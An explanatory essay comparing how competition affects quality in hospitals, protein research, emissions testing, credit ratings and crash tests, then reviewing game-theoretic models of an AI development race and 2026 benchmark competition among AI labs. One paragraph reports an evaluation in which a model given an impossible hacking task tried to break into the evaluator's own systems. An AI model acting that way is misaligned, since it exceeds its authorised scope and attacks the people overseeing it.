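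Carol Propper worked on both studies, so researcher bias is unlikely to explain the opposite results. The most plausible explanation is the difference in pricing. Suppose a treatment costs a hospital £1,800 and the government pays £2,000, so the hospital makes £200 on each additional patient. A better cardiac unit costing £60,000 a year pays for itself if it attracts 300 more patients a year. This is easier with more rivals nearby, because the hospital can draw patients from them and they can't reduce the £200.

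Now suppose hospitals bargain over the price and competition pushes it down to £1,850. The same unit must attract 1,200 more patients to pay for itself, and an agency comparing offers may not notice that the unit is better. The hospital is better off saving the £60,000 and offering a lower price. A fixed price can also fail if it is too low. If the government had paid £1,700, the hospital would have lost money on every patient and had no reason to attract more.

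The two periods also differed in who chose the hospital and in how much they knew about it, so these studies can't isolate the effect of the price.

Both results also rely heavily on heart-attack deaths. Mordoh (2011) explains that researchers like this measure because these deaths are fairly common and hard to hide, and because a hospital has less scope to turn away the sickest patients in an emergency. But someone having a heart attack seldom compares hospitals, so the measure reflects competition only if a hospital that improves to attract other patients also gets better at treating emergencies. Big-city hospitals, which have the most rivals, may also have improved for other reasons, such as adopting new treatments sooner. In the *BMJ*, Bevan and Skellern reviewed the evidence from both periods and questioned whether it supported the government's plans to extend competition further.

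### Races to publish protein structures

Biologists who work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein are in something close to a patent race, since the first team to publish gets most of the credit. They usually can't see how far along their rivals are. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether this makes them rush.

The field is unusually good for the purpose because scientists deposit their finished structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. These scores are objective and comparable between proteins. Hill and Stein combined three of them into a quality index. To estimate how attractive each protein looked beforehand, they predicted how often other scientists would cite its structure, using only what was known before the work began, such as the species it came from and the number of earlier papers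 about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

The promising proteins attracted more races. Two teams worked at once on about 6 per cent of the unpromising proteins and about 10 per cent of the promising ones. A structure typically took 1.8 years to finish, and teams finished those of promising proteins about two and a half months sooner. The structures of the promising proteins, which other scientists most wanted to use, were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

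Adjusting for the size of the protein, a fair guide to difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about 10 per cent, which suggests that the gap does not arise mainly because important proteins are harder. For a better check, Hill and Stein used the roughly one-fifth of their 20,434 structures that came from publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists, so they had much less reason to care about being first. If difficulty explained the poor quality, their work on promising proteins should have suffered just as much.

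| Promising proteins compared with unpromising ones | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | Over 4 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | About 0.4 |

The last column is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. It may be too low, because the structural genomics groups may also have cared a little about being first. The two kinds of scientist produced work of about the same quality on unpromising proteins.

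The structural genomics groups were also faster overall, by more than a year on average, mainly because they seldom stopped to write a paper. So faster work wasn't always worse, and the damage seems to have come from cutting short the stages that improve a structure.

A survey experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told a random subset that a rival team was probably working on it too. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the rest. They also said they would do slightly fewer checks before submitting the paper. An index of six checks fell by 3.4 per cent, and the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment, fell by between 5 and 10 per cent. The project was imaginary, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check. But in a wider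 survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the checks in nearly all of them.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication get 21 per cent fewer citations and are less likely to appear in a top journal. Hill and Stein's 2023 draft estimates that being beaten lowers a team's chance of publishing at all by only 2.6 per cent. A race can evidently lower quality even when the loser keeps most of the prize.

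Hill and Stein found that later work recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, measured by the best version of each structure eventually deposited. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required growing new crystals and starting again. They estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, depending on what counts as a repeat.

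Structural biologists once had a custom that when a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, others left it alone to finish the structure. Teams still competed in the uncertain early stage, where a second team raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but not in the later stage, where patience improves the result. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals have since tried to reduce the advantage of publishing first by promising not to penalise a paper because a rival's came out shortly before.

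### Garages that test their customers' cars

The people who relied on the work in the hospital and protein studies wanted it to be good, but a driver taking an old car for an emissions test mostly wants it to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million of these tests, done by 11,423 licensed garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010.

The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price. Failing a car could lose them a valuable regular customer, because owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 or more a year, and garages typically kept about half of what they charged for such work as gross profit. If a garage passed a polluting car,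 everyone in the neighbourhood breathed the dirtier air.

Bennett and colleagues found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the share of cars that passed by 0.089 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each additional rival prevented about one failure in 80. They estimate that competition accounted for at least 39,000 passes over the four years. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals.

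Garages can be close together for many reasons, and the researchers never saw anyone cheat, so they looked for cases where competition should make no difference.

- Some garages tested only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars or a telephone company's vans, and had no customers to lose. Having more garages nearby did not make them more lenient.
- A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, which also resets the car's checks on itself. The rules let cars built before 2001 take the test with two of these checks incomplete, but newer cars with only one, which made the trick much harder. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars and had little effect on the newer ones.
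- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages. Competition did not noticeably help their cars to pass.

All of this fits cheating to keep customers better than it fits the innocent explanations. But Bennett and colleagues say their results don't definitively show causation, because garages choose where to open.

New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did. They couldn't use a low opening price to attract customers. About 40 per cent of new garages also closed within a year, and a firm that may not survive anyway has less to fear from losing its licence later.

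A stricter limit doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Carmakers have also cheated on emissions tests, most famously Volkswagen, whose cars could detect a laboratory test and run differently during it. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports research linking fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating.

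### A third credit-rating agency

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors use ratings for free, and regulators rely on them to limit the risks that banks and pension funds may take. But the borrowing company usually pays for its own rating, and naturally wants a high one.

Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated credit rating, and many people in Washington hoped that more competition would improve it. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the rise of a third agency, Fitch, to test this hope. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare what the two older agencies did where Fitch was strong and where it was weak.

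Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

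Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation worth less. A strict agency gives up easy fees today to protect its future profits, but a third competitor will take some of those profits however strict the agency is. Mistakes also take years to show, since many bonds run for a decade or more. *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) predicts that agencies with more market power will rate companies more strictly, based on how the bond market punishes biased ratings.

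The claim that competition inflated corporate ratings is in dispute, and the evidence is weaker than for the garages. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster in booming industries, and got similar results when they used only the growth predictable from its 1995 market share. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) studied the same market, allowing for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

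Becker and Milbourn also mention two markets where competition among people who judge companies seems to have helped. One study found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when Standard & Poor's entered a market that previously had only one agency. Perhaps a second agency lets customers switch when the first is careless, while a third mainly reduces everyone's profits, but two cases are too few to tell. Competition also improved stock analysts' forecasts. The investors who use those forecasts pay for them indirectly and find out within months whether an analyst was right.

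### Crash tests on one side of the car

Car buyers can't judge how a car will behave in a crash, but they can look up its safety rating. One of the main sources of these ratings in the United States is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Car insurers fund it, and they have a financial interest in accurate results because they pay for injuries and wrecked cars.

In 2012 the Institute introduced the "small overlap" test. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side. The test imitates a car clipping a tree or the corner of an oncoming car. The impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash, and cars that had done well in older tests often did badly. Of the first 11 models tested, all luxury or near-luxury cars, only three earned one of the top two ratings.

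Carmakers want good ratings to advertise, and they strengthened their cars quickly. In 2016 the Institute published passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had the top rating for protecting the driver. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned the top rating again. Toyota's RAV4 would have earned the lowest of the four ratings. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into its cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the passenger's door came open. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue, which also did poorly, were the two models whose structure visibly differed between the two sides.

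The carmakers had some excuse for protecting the driver first, since every moving car has a driver and many have no passenger. The Institute had even encouraged them to do so if it meant improving more models sooner. But by 2016 they had had four years to protect the passenger too, and a family choosing one of these cars for its top rating had no way of knowing that the rating applied only to the driver's seat.

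The Institute began rating passenger-side protection in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result there for its highest 2018 award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it rated earned the top passenger-side rating. These were different models from the SUVs of 2016, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, and some makers had probably planned the changes already. No one compared makers that had many rivals with makers that had few. The episode is evidence about how firms respond to a published safety score, rather than about how competition itself affects safety.

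### When competition improved quality

The studies cover very different kinds of work, but their results depend fairly consistently on what the people choosing between suppliers wanted and could see.

| Market | Who rewarded the supplier | What they rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1990s | Local public agencies | Low prices and short waits | Shorter waits, more heart-attack deaths |
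| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients, at a fixed price | Care they thought was good | Fewer deaths, shorter stays |
| Protein structures | Journals and other scientists | Important results, published first | Faster work of lower quality |
| Emissions tests | Car owners, at a fixed price | A pass | More lenient tests |
| Corporate credit ratings | The companies being rated | A high rating | Higher, less informative ratings (disputed) |
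| Crash tests | Car buyers | A published rating | Stronger cars, at first mainly on the tested side |

Fixing the price is clearly not enough to protect quality. The NHS after 2006 and New York's garages both had fixed prices, but competition had opposite effects on them. When the price is fixed, providers compete on something else that customers care about. Hospital patients are likely to care about surviving, among other things, whereas garage customers care about getting the certificate.

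Competition among inspectors is therefore particularly risky when the inspected party chooses and pays them, as it would with auditors that AI labs pick. More rivals give the customer more chances to find a lenient one. An inspector can still resist pressure to be lenient if its reputation is valuable and its mistakes come to light quickly, but the rating agencies' mistakes took years to emerge.

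Customers who want quality also need some way to recognise it. Patients can ask their doctor or go by a hospital's reputation, which is rough guidance but evidently better than none. Car buyers had precise information about half of what they wanted to know. Scientists can look up the quality of a protein structure in a public archive, but competition still lowered that quality because the credit went to whoever was first. Publishing a safety score for cars or AI models therefore helps only as far as people reward good scores, and makers may neglect whatever the score leaves out.

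These studies offer less evidence on how many competitors are too many. Bennett and colleagues found the largest effect from the first rival, which suggests that going from one firm to two may matter more than going from five to six. The scientists Hill and Stein studied also reacted strongly to a single rival team. But in both cases the competitors were rewarded for something other than quality. Where the rewards favoured quality, as in the NHS after 2006, patients benefited from having more hospitals to choose from.

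## The first models of an AI race, 2013–2025

Researchers study a race to build AI far more capable than people mostly with mathematical models, because it has left no records like those of hospitals or garages. These models resemble the 1980s models of patent races, but also assume that being careful slows a competitor down and that rushing may cause a disaster.

### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) set out the model that most later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that chooses s = 0.8 therefore lowers its score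 by 0.8 and, if it wins, runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1. For a company, enmity is the prize gap divided by the difference in value between winning and suffering a disaster.

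The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is 2, capability can add up to 2 points to a team's score, while dropping every precaution adds only 1.

### What the teams know

For each of three states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, every team knows every team's capability. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 points more capable than the next team. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake by dropping to just under 0.3. That gives the follower nearly a 0.3 chance of a success worth 1, which beats the 0.25 it expects from letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.5). So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4. The follower would then have to drop to 0.2 to match the leader, which gives it no more than the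 0.2 it can expect by losing. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, where n is the number of teams. Weak teams cut safety the most, because a weak team wins only when its rivals are even weaker, and the extra danger matters to it only if it wins.

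Finally, teams may not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A small cut in safety, ε, then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds a risk of ε. The two effects balance when es/µ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1.

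The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the outcome worse in every row of this table. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, adding teams makes the top two likely to be closer together. The average gap between them falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each has less to lose by cutting safety because it is less likely to win.

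Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. The risk can also be lower when teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, it is 42 per cent when both capabilities are known to both teams and 56 per cent when each team knows only its own. In this case no team is capable enough to feel secure knowing only its own capability, but a team that can see it leads by 0.5 has no need to cut safety.

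### When a small lead may not win

In this model the highest score wins outright, however small the lead. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018) explains that this assumption matters a great deal, because a team just behind the leader can win the whole prize with a tiny cut in safety, which makes the cut nearly always worthwhile.

If a small cut in safety brings only a small gain in the chance of winning, a lab has to compare the two percentage changes. Suppose the cut raises its chance of winning by 10 per cent, from 50 to 55 per cent, but lowers its chance of a safe result by 2 per cent. The ratio of the safety loss to the gain in winning is 0.2. If the labs are equally careful, the cut is then worthwhile only if a rival's victory would be worth at least about a fifth less to the lab than its own.

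Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the contest itself. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, team 1 beats team 2 with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 60 per cent of the time when m is 2, 77 per cent when it is 6, and always in the limit, which is Armstrong's case.

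When the model includes luck, knowing about rivals has two opposite effects. Teams take fewer risks if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety if they learn they are evenly matched. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Below that, teams that know they are evenly matched gain little from a small cut in safety and restore most of it. Weak teams that can't see their rivals keep taking risks because they never learn that the race is effectively over.

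They illustrate the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. One episode can't test a model, but this one casts doubt on the idea that teams are always safer not knowing how far along their rivals are.

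AI labs can use published benchmark scores to judge roughly where their rivals stand. On this reasoning, that knowledge does harm mainly if a lab with a slightly better model gets most of the market.

### Laggards who can still win

Armstrong's race is over in one step, so nobody can wait and learn. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), two rival states repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. Their understanding improves by chance from level 1 to level 3, where the technology becomes completely safe. At level 2, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that it understands well. At level 1, it can only wait or deploy something it barely understands.

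In one of their examples, each attempt to deploy the most powerful version of a technology carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster, and each attempt to deploy the well-understood version carries a 1 per cent risk. A laggard that dreads losing, and whose technology is good enough to have a real chance of winning, will accept the 11 per cent risk. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at a 1 per cent risk, so a closer race is safer. But a laggard that can tolerate losing, or whose technology is too weak, holds off deploying. The race then becomes more dangerous if it catches up, because it starts deploying too.

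Stafford and colleagues compare competitors to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind accept defeat, and level runners may still win fairly, but a runner a little way back may see cutting a corner as the only chance of winning. The leader may also take more risk, to finish before that runner causes a disaster. If AI labs behave similarly, the lab most tempted to cut safety could be third or fourth in the rankings rather than one of the top two.

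In the same model, a partial improvement in safety can increase the overall risk. In the example with low enmity, if one state is ahead and deploying the most powerful version carries a 21 per cent risk of disaster, both states wait, and the race ends in disaster about 4 per cent of the time. If safety research reduces the 21 per cent to 16, both deploy immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 17 per cent. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall risk, because the states are already deploying.

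### Cheaper computing power

Labs have to buy their capability, and much of the money goes on computing power. In the model that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) present in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance (p) and safety (s):

p = B·(computing for performance)^β and s = A·(computing for safety)^α · p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more computing. The last term makes safety harder to achieve as performance rises, and θ sets how much harder. The variable s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means nine-to-one odds.

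Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper computing leads two identical labs to double the computing they use for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, 9-to-1 odds of safety improve to 10.7 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they worsen to 7.6 to 1, because the added performance reduces safety by more than the added safety computing improves it. Cheaper computing makes identical labs less safe whenever θ is greater than α/β.

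A government or a cloud company could also give one lab a discount. A very large discount makes the race safe, since the other labs can't keep up and the favoured lab no longer needs to hurry. But if safety gets much harder as performance rises, a modest discount for the weaker lab can do harm, because it makes the two labs evenly matched and leads both to cut corners on safety. Helping the stronger lab is then better, though helping neither may be better still.

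Jensen and colleagues found that helping the more careful lab works reliably only if that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than the other lab thinks it is, and only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. If the labs differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, a discount for the more fearful one may push the other to cut corners to keep up. These results come from solving the model for many combinations of parameter values rather than from proofs. They also assume a fixed prize, so a lab with a huge lead has no reason to keep improving performance.

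### Labs that copy what pays

Real managers may never work out an equilibrium. The computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors instead modelled a population of developers who copy whatever seems to work for others. A simple example of two labs competing for a prize of 100 shows the effect of copying. A careless lab always beats a careful one, and two labs of the same kind are equally likely to win. Careful labs never cause a disaster, but a careless winner causes one 40 per cent of the time, which destroys the prize.

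| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful lab expects | 50 | 0 |
| A careless lab expects | 60 | 30 |

Careless labs do better against both kinds of rival, so others copy them until every lab is careless and expects a payoff of 30 instead of 50. The problem may be worse when disasters are rare, because if none has happened yet, the careless labs are the ones winning.

Suppose a government fines every careless lab 15. The second row becomes 45 and 15, and careful labs earn more on average only if they already make up more than three-quarters of the population. Below that, carelessness still spreads. With a fine above 30, careful labs earn more whatever their initial share. As Jensen and colleagues report, Han and co-authors (2021) found that both taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can reduce risk, but only taxes can slow innovation needlessly.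 This could happen if a government fined labs for skipping a check that prevents very little harm.

In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered much the same four outcomes when they asked what would make AI labs cooperate on safety. A lab is more likely to take care if it gains a lot when both labs are careful (the 50), loses little by being the only careful one (the 0), gains little by being the only careless one (the 60), and if both labs suffer badly when neither is careful (the 30). The fine of 15 could equally represent lost customers or the expected cost of lawsuits, so markets and liability can support safety without any agreement between labs.

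The last factor is trust. With the penalty of 15, a lab should be careful only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that its rival will be too. Askell and colleagues therefore recommended joint safety research and more outside oversight of the labs' work, both of which could raise that confidence.

### Would a lab risk its own disaster?

In the unpublished *AI races*, Toby Ord argues that labs are unlikely to race all the way to the bottom on safety. A lab that cuts safety to get ahead may cause a disaster that ruins the lab too, and Ord thinks other options are better for everyone than an equilibrium with very little safety. For example, labs could choose at random which of them drops out, or agree to enforce a single rule, such as requiring labs to publish their safety research.

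Armstrong's payoffs show how much labs could gain this way. If two equally matched teams both choose a safety level of 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.075. If they instead toss a coin and the loser drops out, the winner can take full care, and each team's expected payoff before the toss is 0.75. Even a team that quits without a coin toss gets 0.5 if its rival then takes full care, as a lone team in the model would.

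With enmity at 1, the coin toss is still worth 0.5 to each team, compared with 0.05 from racing, but quitting is worth nothing. The loser of the toss would want to start again, so the teams would need a way to enforce the result. Ord's argument is therefore strongest where losing is bearable or labs can make binding promises.

Fear of disaster may not be enough by itself to stop labs from cutting safety. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models competitors that each decide how far to loosen the restrictions on their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any competitor goes past a limit that nobody knows in advance, a disaster destroys everyone. If two labs are evenly matched, one that thinks a disaster is 100 times as bad as winning is good will still accept an additional risk of up to about 1 in 200 to raise its chance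 of winning from a half to near certainty. The other lab then does the same, which returns both to a half chance of winning, with a higher risk of disaster. If small advantages are decisive enough, this continues until neither lab has any restrictions left.

Polborn finds that less decisive contests can also have safer equilibria. Complete recklessness is always a possible equilibrium, though, because one careful lab can't prevent a disaster that a reckless rival causes.

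Labs may also misjudge their own interests. A post on the AI Impacts blog argues that people are racing to build AI even though going fast is not clearly good for them, and compares them to champions playing chess when all the prizes are for checkers. If so, explaining the risks to the labs could slow them down even if the market stayed the same.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how bad it is to lose. A lab that would still have a good business in second place has little reason to take risks to win, so sharing the prize helps. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack extend Armstrong's model with a promise by every lab to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the labs pledge half and value those causes as highly as their own profits, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. For five teams that know each other's capabilities,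 that cuts the risk in the first table from 67 to 45 per cent. But every lab must join and trust the winner to pay, and a company that has just won control of a vast market may be hard to hold to its promise.

The models also differ on who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong's model only the winner can, so an extra rival makes a team less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a reckless lab can destroy itself even if it would have lost, and adding rivals does not reduce that risk. But with more rivals, a slight advantage is less likely to decide who wins. Polborn therefore finds that a second competitor makes the race dangerous and further ones make it less so, at least when labs fear disaster much more than losing. The question is still open. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a newer model in which more firms make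 the race riskier.

Emery-Xu and colleagues considered an intermediate case, where overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's, so each team can rely partly on the other's care. When the weights are equal, enmity is 0.9 and neither team knows its own or the other's capability, each team chooses 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety mattered, unless it would have taken full care anyway.

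In Armstrong's and Polborn's models, a disaster hurts every competitor as badly as the one that caused it. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still hold if the harm falls mostly on the state that deploys the technology, although a leader then has no reason to hurry to prevent its rival's disaster. Harm that falls mostly on outsiders is more worrying, because Ord's argument depends on labs fearing harm to themselves.

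Armstrong and colleagues assume that any added safety slows a team down, as testing before release does. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be zero or negative, so that better performance makes safety no harder to achieve, or even easier. They give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe.

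## AI labs compete on benchmarks, 2023–2026

The predictions of theoretical models of an AI race depend on how many labs compete, how close they are and how much the runner-up gets. By December 2026 there was a real market to compare with these models, in which the leading labs were weeks apart and charged similar prices.

### Three labs at the front

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, designs and publishes ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from 14 companies between June and November 2026. These are the best scores of seven of them.

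| Company | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Thinking Machines | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| xAI | 67.1% | 10.1% |
| Meta | 57.5% | 0.4% |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are well ahead. The table may exaggerate the gap, because some of the other entries, such as DeepSeek's, are small, cheap models and the scores don't all come from the same test setup. But the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, also found a gap, reporting that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

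Labs hold benchmark records only briefly. On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic took the record from OpenAI in July after 15 days, and OpenAI took it back 40 days later with 99.95 per cent. Google passed 97 per cent six weeks after that, and Anthropic did so after nearly ten weeks. Catching up took longer on ARC-AGI-2, where Anthropic took 11 weeks to pass OpenAI's July score and Google took four months.

Other companies are further behind the leaders. The best commercial model of December 2025 scored 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Anthropic had 89 per cent by June 2026, and DeepSeek reached 78 per cent in October. The top score passed DeepSeek's level between December and June, which puts DeepSeek four to ten months behind on this test.

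OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same for their top models, $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, as Willison (2026) points out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. The matching prices suggest that the lab with the best benchmark score does not win every customer, since a lab that did could charge what it liked. Each lab had cut its price by 20 per cent. One day in September the two released new models about an hour apart, and Willison, in *10 posts tagged “gpt-6-astra”*, wrote of "a new price war".

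Equal prices suggest that a lab can come second on a benchmark and keep a good business, although one lab may still earn more revenue by selling far more than another. In Armstrong's model, a lab that can do well in second place would be less willing to take risks to win. But Aghion and colleagues argued that a price war between equals makes each of them want to pull ahead.

Many customers can switch models easily. Willison added the new OpenAI models to a programming tool on the day they came out, and the makers of the coding agent Devin planned to use GPT-6 Astra from launch day. Switching is probably harder for a company that has built its software around one lab's special features, such as a way of storing the model's earlier reasoning.

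Buyers can compare prices and benchmark scores in minutes, but they can't compare safety work that quickly, and people outside the labs remain exposed to harm. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that AISI had accidentally given an impossible hacking task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt did no damage, but any damage would have fallen on parties other than the lab that trained the model.

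### How a score becomes a sale

Labs lead their launch announcements with benchmark scores. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. In the same paragraph, OpenAI also advertises a result from a safety test it built, which measures how often a model goes beyond its authorised target.

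Two months later, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher at 5 per cent of the cost. OpenAI added that Fable's results left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model.

Careful customers use benchmark scores to make a shortlist. Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) advises developers to pick candidates from a leaderboard, try them on their own tasks and choose the cheapest one that is good enough. For these customers, one model's two-point lead over another matters very little once both are on the shortlist.

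Investors and job applicants can't easily run such trials, so public scores may influence them more, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released a cheap model with scores close to those of OpenAI's best, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed people that spring. Meta then set out to recruit from its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. In both cases, people were reacting to more than benchmark scores.

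### Questions the model has already seen

Labs train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked for this by writing more than 1,000 new problems in the style of a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models did about equally well on both. Testers had used near-copies of benchmarks in the same way to expose tuned compilers and graphics drivers.

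ARC Prize tries to prevent the problem by keeping questions secret and reporting record scores only on hidden tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The report also describes a limit of secrecy, "knowledge-dependent overfitting", where a model does well on hidden tasks partly because it already knows a lot about tasks of that kind.

### The best of 27 trials

On the website LMArena, people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let some companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

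If all 27 versions are equally good and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53 per cent of votes, but it can easily change the order of closely rated models.

Versions of a model do differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly honest product development, as long as the lab then releases it. Meta did not release the version it entered in April 2025, an experimental one tuned for conversation that came second in LMArena's ranking. The version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy didn't match what it expected from companies, and changed the policy.

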